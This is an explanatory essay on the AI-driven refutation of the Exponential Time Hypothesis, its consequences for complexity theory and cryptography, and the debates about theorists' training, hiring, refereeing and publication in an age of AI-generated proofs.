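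## What happens to results and systems that rest on unproved assumptions?

When somebody disproves an assumption, the theorems that depend on it remain true, but they no longer give a reason to believe their conclusions. A weaker assumption can often support nearly the same conclusions. A disproved assumption does more harm in encryption, because anyone who kept copies of old encrypted messages may then be able to read them.

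### Why theorists build on assumptions

Theorists can rarely prove lower bounds, but a single assumption can explain why many separate searches for faster algorithms have failed. One such search was for a faster way to compute *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of n letters, or 10¹² steps for a million letters, and nobody had improved on it by much. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that an algorithm taking n^1.99 steps, or n to any other fixed power below 2, would refute the *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH). SETH says that if the conditions in a satisfiability problem are long enough, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^v assignments to its v variables.

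A newspaper headline turned this into the claim that computer scientists had spent 40 years looking for a solution that doesn't exist. Vardi then wrote an editorial about the "moral hazard" of such assumptions. Indyk replied in Geomblog's *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) that the paper's title stated the assumption, and that most people he had discussed it with thought it was true. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 showed that this assumption, SETH, is also false, because they eventually do far better than 2ⁿ for every fixed length of condition. Backurs and Indyk's theorem still stands, but it no longer explains why nobody has found a much faster method.

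### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

ETH says that there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

2^(cn) × L^O(1)

where n is the number of variables and L is the length of the formula. The second factor is only a polynomial and hardly matters. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that the same c has to work against every algorithm. Refuting ETH therefore takes an algorithm within this time limit for every c, however small.

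The best earlier algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ steps, which is 2^(0.386n). For 100 variables that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every assignment. Since 2005, researchers had lowered the base, 1.307, only in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

It even counts the solutions instead of just finding out whether there is one. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is:

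| Number of variables n | Exponent in the new bound |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | n |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75n |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.5n |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31n |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 0.19n |

The fraction in front of n eventually falls below any positive c, so ETH is false, but it falls very slowly. Even with a constant of 1, the new bound would beat 2^(0.386n) only above about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

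The actual constants are much worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's published method would become faster than the best earlier algorithms only at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Majdoddin's improvements, worked out with Claude, lower this to about 2^(8.6 billion).

The algorithm's structure explains these numbers. It turns the counting problem into a network of K nodes, with a string of bits on every link and a table of numbers at every node. The answer is a sum over all possible strings, which the algorithm computes by merging groups of nodes and then treating the merged network in the same way. Each extra level of merging squares the number of nodes the method needs and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. With t levels, K is about 2^(2ᵗ) and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of (√2)ᵗ, which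 equals √(log K) and explains the square root in the bound. Halving the exponent takes two more levels, so the network needs K⁴ nodes instead of K.

### The review of the proofs

OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and Lean accepted it the next day. Anthropic's model also found a proof on 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

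OpenAI asked Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed ETH, and Williams, who had long doubted it, to organize an independent review. According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, the reviewers are unpaid, sign no confidentiality agreements and publish their own conclusions. OpenAI also gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation for workshops and conferences on results found by AI.

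The three reviewers said that nobody should take their involvement as certification and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* adds that, the day before, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers access before others.

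The review was still under way in late October, according to the latest accounts. Other researchers have not waited for it, which is reasonable given the Lean proofs. Two people working separately calculated the sizes at which Anthropic's published algorithm starts to beat exhaustive search, and Majdoddin reports that the paper's own calculations agree with both. This isn't a full check of the written proof, but it shows that people can already follow the algorithm well enough to analyse and improve it.

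### What happened to one conditional theorem

*Cluster Editing* is the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most k links can split a network into separate groups, with each point linked to every other point in its group. Researchers once conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time 2^(o(k)) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, where o(k) is anything that grows more slowly than k. Others soon refuted the conjecture, but only on the assumption that ETH is true. They reduced 3-SAT to Cluster Editing in such a way that an algorithm that fast would also solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows.

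The reduction is still valid, but without ETH it no longer rules anything out, so the conjecture was open again. The fast algorithm for 3-SAT didn't settle it, because the reduction shows how to solve 3-SAT using Cluster Editing, and a new algorithm for Cluster Editing requires a reduction in the other direction. In November, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) showed how to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into one for Cluster Editing. Together with the fast 3-SAT algorithm, this proved the original conjecture.

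Some problems, such as *Vertex Cover*, the problem of choosing a few points that touch every link in a network, benefit immediately because suitable reductions to 3-SAT already exist. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains why others may not, especially those whose solution has to be a connected piece of the network. The natural way to express connectedness for n points uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent larger than n, so it is worse than the bound for trying all 2ⁿ sets of points.

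### Replacing the assumption

Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Most of the damage seems repairable. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. The paper proves that SH is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't refute SH, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n, even n^0.001.

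Many old lower bounds survive with a slightly smaller exponent:

| Problem | Time that ETH ruled out | Time that SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, n variables | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Planar 3-SAT, n variables | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

Planar 3-SAT is 3-SAT restricted to formulas whose diagrams can be drawn without crossing lines. The standard reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a planar one of size about s². An algorithm that solved planar formulas of size N in time 2^(N^0.49) would therefore solve the original in time about 2^(s^0.98), which would contradict SH.

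The result in the last row of the table can't be recovered from SH. In k × k Clique, the points of a network form a square grid, and the task is to choose one from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. ETH implied that the obvious method was essentially the best possible. SH is too coarse to distinguish k log k from k, so a much faster algorithm might exist. Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming that no such algorithm exists, which would preserve the old results but add another unproved assumption.

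SH has some evidence in its favor beyond the lack of a counterexample. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm built on the same pattern of merging as Anthropic's can save enough to refute it. The theorem doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm, which works differently. Brunner and colleagues have drawn up a "line of succession" of weaker assumptions in case SH fails too.

By contrast, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, so theorems that had assumed it, such as the 0.878 limit on approximating MAX-CUT, now depend only on P ≠ NP. Experts' beliefs were a poor guide in both cases, since many had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture and most had accepted ETH.

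### Does the refutation make P = NP more likely?

The refutation of ETH makes P = NP somewhat more likely, but the new algorithms are far from polynomial time. A polynomial running time, written as a power of 2, has an exponent of at most a fixed multiple of log n. For 2⁶⁴ variables, log n is 64, while the exponent in the new bound is about 10¹⁹, even with the hidden constant set to 1.

ETH implies P ≠ NP, so losing it removes one way for P ≠ NP to be true. If someone gave P ≠ NP a probability p and ETH a probability e, then learning only that ETH is false should change the first to

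(p − e) / (1 − e)

Someone who had been 97% confident in P ≠ NP and 90% confident in ETH would now be only 70% confident in P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence fell only from 97% to 95%, which by this formula fits an earlier confidence in ETH of about 40%. But the algorithms also showed that ETH fails only narrowly. SH, which also implies P ≠ NP, is still plausible, so even people who had been sure of ETH can reasonably have lost less confidence in P ≠ NP than the formula suggests.

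### Cryptography's assumptions

A proof that an encryption scheme is secure is usually conditional too, because it assumes that some problem is hard. For RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in use, that problem is closely related to factoring the product of two large primes. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to establish security, because it concerns the worst case of NP-complete problems, while encryption needs almost every key to be hard to break.

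A theorist can keep most of a paper that assumes ETH by assuming SH instead. The refutation of ETH doesn't threaten encryption either, since the algorithms are useless at any realistic size. But in Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, Impagliazzo warned that later work could require stronger encryption and expose data that people protected years ago. Stronger encryption wouldn't protect messages that an eavesdropper had already copied.

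AI has found several more direct weaknesses:

- In July 2026 Anthropic reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* says that Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence in it.
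- In early November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, an outdated size. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys together.
- On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two new encryption standards, but it is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The other three increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices with less structure.

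### What is confirmed, and what is rumour?

Aaronson wrote on 25 November that laboratories were almost certainly holding unpublished cryptographic results. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods.

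There are still only rumours about which systems are affected and how badly. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says cryptography behind Ethereum's validators is 'no longer comfortably safe'* (2026) reports claims that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, attributes to "whisper networks". The claims point to *elliptic curves*, the mathematics behind most cryptocurrency wallets. Buterin guesses that the security of one already weak system might have dropped from about 78 bits to about 60. Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so that drop would make an attack about 260,000 times easier.

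The rumour has circumstantial support. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a common elliptic curve (Zvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). But the new standards would replace elliptic curves in any case, because a large quantum computer could break them. A few days before the announcement, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, had predicted that no attack with an ordinary computer would break RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes people use (Freedom Bunker, *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy*, 2026).

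### Should laboratories publish the attacks?

The main reason to withhold an attack is that replacing cryptography is slow. A company can often fix a software bug within days, but a failed assumption affects every system that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to be replacing their own cryptography into the first half of 2027, even on an accelerated schedule. If they published a practical attack now, criminals and foreign governments could use it long before most organizations had switched.

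Secrecy also has drawbacks. The Block's *'Big comms failure'* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell by around 12% on 3 December after vague warnings from US agencies and technology companies. Binji Pande, of the Ethereum research group EthLabs, thought the agencies and companies should have followed the usual responsible disclosure process or said nothing. Vague information can also lead people to the wrong fix. Before Anthropic's lattice papers came out, one commentator inferred from rumours that developers would abandon lattice schemes. After seeing the work, cryptographers advised continuing the move to the new standards, which include lattice schemes.

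Buterin proposes a compromise in which laboratories name the target and severity of each attack but keep the method secret. This would tell defenders what to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look, which could be enough for them to find the method. Two companies' models refuted ETH on the same day, by different methods, so a third company with a comparable model might need little more than a hint. But this also weakens the case for secrecy, since a rival may find the attack without a hint. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the two companies made a similar point in defending their research. It also relays a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked them to suspend that research.

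Saying which system is affected and how severely seems better than giving a warning without those details when a replacement is ready, as it is for elliptic curves. The case for giving details is weaker when a system has no tested replacement, because its users could do little with the information.

There are no binding rules yet for disclosing attacks on cryptographic systems. In late November, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on disclosure. The group wants laboratories to report which systems they attacked, which ones resisted and how much effort each attempt took. One member, Chris Peikert, also wants laboratories to give academic cryptographers access to their best models, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Reports of failed attacks would be useful because trust in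 a cryptographic system comes mostly from its record of surviving attacks. If laboratories publish only their successes, outsiders can't tell whether a system has resisted a strong model or no model has tried to break it.

The group also recommends *hybrid* schemes, which combine two systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each independently had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance that both would fail would be 0.25%. The real figure is probably higher, because an AI model that can break one may well be able to break the other.

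## What would it mean for students, careers and publication?

Universities train theoretical computer scientists to prove theorems, and hire and promote them largely on the theorems they prove. AI makes a theorem much weaker evidence of its author's ability, even if AI doesn't surpass people at the rest of research. The right response depends on the field's purpose.

### What is the field for?

If the field exists to produce answers, AI being able to prove most of the theorems is simply good news. It makes little sense to pay a doctoral student for a year to find a proof that a model can find for $5. A small staff could choose the questions and check that the formal statements match the intended ones.

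Goldberg (2026), who heads computer science at Oxford, takes the view in *Mathematics and AI* that if the field exists for human understanding, a proof nobody has understood has achieved little so far. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which AI disproved in July 2026 with a counterexample of a few lines. Anyone can check it, but Goldberg thinks it teaches people almost nothing. Goldberg finds a different fault in Lean proofs, comparing them to walking directions that specify every footstep, so that the walker arrives without having learned the route.

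A third possible aim is to train people. Somebody has to be accountable for the mathematics behind encryption or vaccine trials, and *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands (Brune and van Erven, 2026), argues that only people can be. Society has ways to hold a person responsible for a bad choice of model, but none that work on an AI system. This argument holds even if AI is better than people at every proof.

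The field might also exist to supply useful methods. In a dialogue on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow says people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for new theorems. But anyone who wants a related theorem can now ask ChatGPT to adapt the old proof, so a technique can be useful without any person learning it. Gasarch, the other speaker, ends up defending reading proofs for personal enlightenment, like reading a history book without planning to write a paper about it.

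Researchers rarely had to choose between these aims in the past, because proving a hard theorem usually served all of them.

### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Terence Tao has described this change as a move from *proof scarcity* to *proof abundance*. In Brune and van Erven's summary, correct proofs of hard results used to be rare and difficult to produce, and journals, careers, prizes and doctoral programmes developed around rewarding them. In an October lecture reported by The Indian Express, Tao argued that optimizing for problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compares open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. The insights from failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, and people may never gain them if a machine solves the problem first.

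Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP is a good test of this idea. Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme, had set out to attack P versus NP with algebraic geometry, and its first goal was to separate the permanent from the determinant. The proof did this with essentially no algebraic geometry, and Fortnow could not say what that meant for the programme. The programme's methods may still be valuable, but the people developing them no longer have that first goal to work towards.

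Tao's argument is weaker for problems that nobody was exploring, which probably include many of the 4,000 that OpenAI's model attempted. A quick answer can also save people from wasted work. Fortnow points out that theorists can now stop trying to prove that finding three numbers that add up to zero takes n² steps.

Mathematicians had begun to organize before most of these results appeared. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* reports that more than 3,000 of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, an open letter from June 2026 that urges researchers to verify AI-assisted work and cite its sources properly. According to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*, the declaration also warns that institutions may start to reward AI use for its own sake, which would distort hiring and funding and leave out researchers who lack access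 to AI or don't want to use it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, doesn't want to use it. In an endorsement reproduced in *End of Civilization News* (Woit, 2026), he says he works on mathematical ideas without AI because they need to grow over years, like children.

### A doctoral problem that AI finished

Henry Yuen's account of OpenAI's August theorem about quantum games shows what a student can gain from a hard problem. As a graduate student, Yuen spent days, nights and weekends trying to understand Ran Raz's theorem about ordinary games and extend it to players who share quantum particles. Yuen learned a lot of mathematics this way, but the most important lesson was "that I could solve hard problems that (some) people cared about". Yuen doesn't think the problem was close to the most important in quantum information theory, so what the student gained depended little on the problem's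 importance to the field.

OpenAI's proof starts where Yuen's 2016 paper stopped, which Yuen found gratifying. It gets further by using tricks that specialists in neighbouring areas of mathematics probably know. Yuen thought that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but could not see why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else it might prove. The model's published reasoning goes straight from the problem to the key idea. Yuen spent a frustrating hour asking ChatGPT about it.

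The field has an answer to the problem, but understanding it and finding any reusable method will take longer. Yuen already had the training that came from working on the problem, because no machine could solve it when Yuen was a student. Somebody starting today could work on the same question for two years and learn the same mathematics, but would not get the same proof of their ability. Yuen also asks what comes next for established researchers. AI may soon solve the handful of favourite problems Yuen has thought about for 15 years, and new favourites aren't easy to find.

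### Training doctoral students

A good doctoral problem has to be easy enough for a beginner, but no one else should solve it before the student finishes. If AI has a 30% chance each year of solving a given problem, the problem has a 24% chance of staying open for four years. For a thesis built on three independent problems, the chance that all three stay open is about 1%. Even with a yearly risk of only 10%, that chance is about 28%.

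Goldberg thinks it is already very difficult, and probably impossible, to identify suitable problems. Goldberg expects AI to dominate mathematics for about 20 years, after which progress will again need new ideas from people, and argues that if young people leave now, nobody will have the training to supply those ideas. This argument assumes that AI will never produce such ideas, which Goldberg believes but offers little evidence for. Goldberg also argues that if the purpose of research is human understanding, the field needs people who are able to understand. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

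Students could learn by explaining proofs instead of finding them. Fortnow recalls on Computational Complexity that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten draft of Johan Håstad's *switching lemma*, now a standard tool for proving lower bounds. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none. Students could practise explaining the intuition behind the many messy proofs AI has produced. Noam Nisan once told Fortnow that a badly written proof can lead to better understanding, because readers have to work out the details themselves.

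A recent graduate, siddevic, has a more ambitious proposal. A student would collect all the theoretical papers in one subfield, have AI translate them into a shared Lean database, and then look for gaps, connections and better conjectures. The university would judge the student on how far this work advanced the subfield. The plan is attractive as long as people are better than AI at judging which conjectures matter, but it gives the student much less to do if they aren't.

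Students will also have to decide how much proving to hand over. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) describe taking three weeks to write a paper that would normally have taken months, using AI tools that can turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. It is unclear how someone who has never struggled through a full proof would learn to write a good sketch.

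Senior researchers give conflicting advice. In *ai is a meteor dont be a dinosaur*, Barak (2026) urges students to adapt, after finding that many at Harvard used only the basic chatbot their university provides. A commenter who had learned complexity theory from Barak's textbook called the post tone-deaf. A column from the Institute of Mathematical Statistics passes on a colleague's advice to introduce doctoral students to other fields and to careers outside universities. The colleague predicts that within three to five years, the remaining theoretical mathematicians will work more like humanities scholars, explaining arguments instead of producing them.

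### What does a paper show about its author?

An example with invented numbers shows how AI can make papers nearly useless for hiring. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are exceptionally able. Before AI, 12 of those 20 had solved a well-known problem, as had 8 of the other 80, so 60% of the applicants with such a result were exceptional. If AI raises those numbers to 19 and 68, only 22% of the applicants with such a result are exceptional, barely more than the 20% in the whole pool.

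A group of theory faculty has responded with two guidelines, which Fortnow quotes on Computational Complexity. The first is that departments should consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. The second is that they should test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. The cut-off date is sensible for now, but it favours people who were publishing before July 2026, because students who start their doctorates this year will have only three works considered.

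Blackboard tests also take far more time than counting papers. Goldberg's department gets many hundreds of applications for each faculty position and cannot interview everyone, so it would still need a way to choose whom to test. Recommendation letters used to help, but Fortnow says many now seem to be AI-generated. AI could read all the applications or conduct first interviews, though he suspects computer science departments would be uneasy about it. siddevic fears that if papers stop counting, universities will rely even more on famous advisers and institutions. A summit report that the organizers present on Planet Musings urges mathematics departments to change what they can now, even if this temporarily means more work for faculty.

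Authorship raises a similar problem. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so the order has never shown who did what, and AI adds another contributor whose share is unknown. On the same blog, Computational Complexity, Gasarch imagines asking AI for a proof that P ≠ NP, rewriting it to make it readable, and disclosing that his contribution was mostly exposition. He asks whether a leading conference should accept the paper and whether he should get the million-dollar prize.

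The answers depend on what each reward is for. A conference that exists to spread important results should accept the paper. A prize meant to recognize a person's achievement has little to reward except the exposition, although that may be very valuable. OpenAI's August result on groups connected earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts emerged when people engaged with the proof. A hiring committee that rewards whoever solves a problem first would undervalue this kind of work, which Tao wants the field to reward.

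### Refereeing and the new conference rules

Refereeing takes a lot of expert time. First Proof's June round needed 30 specialists for up to 40 short answers. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would have needed about 540 specialists, and many of those manuscripts are probably harder to read. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi objected in The Indian Express to giving researchers the "unpaid labour" of checking proofs that may not have been written for people.

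STOC, one of the field's two main conferences, changed its rules for papers due on 2 November 2026. Computational Complexity lists the main changes:

- Submissions carry their authors' names again, which STOC had removed in 2023. All authors must be human and take responsibility for the paper.
- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
- Authors must submit an identical version to arXiv before the deadline.
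- At least one author must present a video of 20–30 minutes that explains the work.
- Authors must disclose substantive AI use, but not copy-editing.
- Reviewers may use language models to help them, if the authors consent.

The video tests whether at least one author understands the paper, and it makes mass submission more laborious. Fortnow worries that the video could disadvantage people who are not native speakers of English, and that the limit of five could hurt students whose advisers write many papers. The arXiv rule is also harder to follow because arXiv now limits submissions to two a month. Someone with five papers for the November deadline could not have waited until October to post them all, unless co-authors submitted some.

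Gasarch asks what purpose disclosing AI use serves, since he understands that STOC will not hold it against a paper. Authors are already responsible for errors, and referees should look for them anyway. One answer is that AI-written proofs tend to give too little detail at the hardest step, so a referee who knows that AI wrote a proof can check that step first. Disclosures will become less reliable if departments use them in hiring because, as Fortnow points out, authors will then word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

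Goldberg would go further and give AI-generated proofs their own section of arXiv. Every proof there would need a Lean certificate, and people could attach explanations or better arguments. The certificates would spare referees most of the checking, but requiring them would have excluded more than half of OpenAI's October results when they came out. Complexity theory would be affected most because it is so awkward to formalize.

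Goldberg also thinks journals shouldn't consider papers that credit AI with major contributions, and accepts that this would tempt authors to lie. The rule would penalize authors for being honest. A journal would have to reject Khanna, Putterman and Song's paper on minimum spanning trees, which credits a model with the main ideas, but could accept the same work from authors who didn't disclose the model's role.

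### Jobs and funding

The evidence on jobs is mostly anecdotal. In November, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that the job market for computer science graduates was still declining and reducing undergraduate enrolment, though he gave no figures. He expected this to reduce demand for professors, but he saw quite a few departments advertising several positions, perhaps because they were creating AI programmes. Hiring was mostly at well-funded universities, while many others had cuts or freezes. He expects the strongest theory students to find good positions and the next tier to struggle more than in the past.

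None of this shows that AI is replacing theorists. Fortnow also blames visa policy, university finances and the falling number of young people. Growing demand for AI courses may be creating jobs for theorists who can teach them. Some people appear to be leaving by choice. siddevic decided against a postdoctoral position partly because of uncertainty about the field, and a forum post, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, says that senior researchers are moving to AI labs. Neither source can show how common this is.

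Research money seems to be moving towards AI. Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that in autumn 2025 the US National Science Foundation launched an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics while cutting the budgets of the institute's sister institutes. In October 2026, China launched an alliance of eight institutions that aims to bring together more than 1,000 scientists to build AI for mathematics. OpenAI's $5 million for the Simons Foundation pays people to study AI's results, work that few other funders have had time to support. But if the field wants independent judgments of those results, it shouldn't depend for long on money from the company that produced them.

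### Who can take part?

AI lets more people contribute to the field. The Washington Post describes how Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about flows in networks and prompted it again after each failure. ChatGPT eventually found a counterexample, which Rybin checked and posted online. In an AFP interview published by The Standard, Ryan Williams said that some people may no longer want to work in the field, while others may feel motivated to join.

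But the newcomers depend on a few companies for access to the models. In the same interview, Ramamohan Paturi said that this concentration raises questions about who can participate, who gets in early and who shapes the research agenda. Other researchers may be able to read a published proof but not use the model that found it. Russell Impagliazzo added that access to the model is the closest substitute for hearing a human author explain their thinking.

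The cost of using AI puts academics at little disadvantage on ordinary problems but a large one on famous problems, at least until prices fall. A public model answered First Proof's questions for about $5 per correct answer, which almost any researcher can afford, while the Navier–Stokes proof reportedly cost around $15 million. Cheap access would also cause problems. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if anyone can rent a model as good as a Fields medallist for $100 a month.

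### Which reforms make sense in either future?

People may continue to direct AI and improve its results, or AI may pass the team threshold, after which people add nothing. The Washington Post reports that at a meeting in August, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck suggested that mathematics might come to resemble software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work on one problem, or museum curation, with people selecting from AI's discoveries. Daniel Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" about a worst case in which human expertise disappears, though he thinks this is unlikely.

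| Reform | If people direct AI | If people add nothing to its results |
|---|---|---|
| Judge candidates on what they understand | Finds people who can steer AI and catch its mistakes | Finds people who can explain and teach |
| Limit submissions | Saves referees' time | Saves readers' time |
| Archive machine-checked proofs with commentary | Gives researchers results to build on | Helps people understand the results |
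| Train students to direct AI | Essential | Little use for research |
| Disclose AI's role | Shows a human share that varies | Tells readers little, since AI did all of it |
| Widen access to the best models | Lets more people contribute | Lets more people ask their own questions |
| Keep AI-led papers out of journals | Excludes some of the best work | Leaves room for human exposition |

The first three reforms and wider access are worth pursuing now. Training students to direct AI relies on the first future happening, while keeping AI-led papers out of journals makes sense only in the second. Students' own choices also depend on which future they expect. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) observes that somebody who expects AI to replace people within a few years should perhaps make money quickly, while somebody who expects it to amplify their abilities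 should build skills that complement it.

Even the reforms that suit both futures depend on somebody paying people to understand results they did not produce. In *Random Walking with AI*, Mathis recalls a panel that discussed a world in which a machine supplies all the mathematical facts. Some panellists thought researchers might turn to communicating those facts, as priests teach a text they didn't write. Elchanan Mossel objected, citing what the internet did to journalism, presumably meaning that people may want explanations but not pay enough to employ the explainers.

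Universities would do more harm by wrongly ending the training of theorists than by wrongly continuing it. If they continue and AI turns out not to need theorists, they will have spent some salaries on people who understand the subject. But if they stop and theorists turn out to be necessary, replacing them could take a decade or more, and there may be few people left to teach new ones. Goldberg's minimum, a small group of people who keep the skills, would reduce that risk at little expense.
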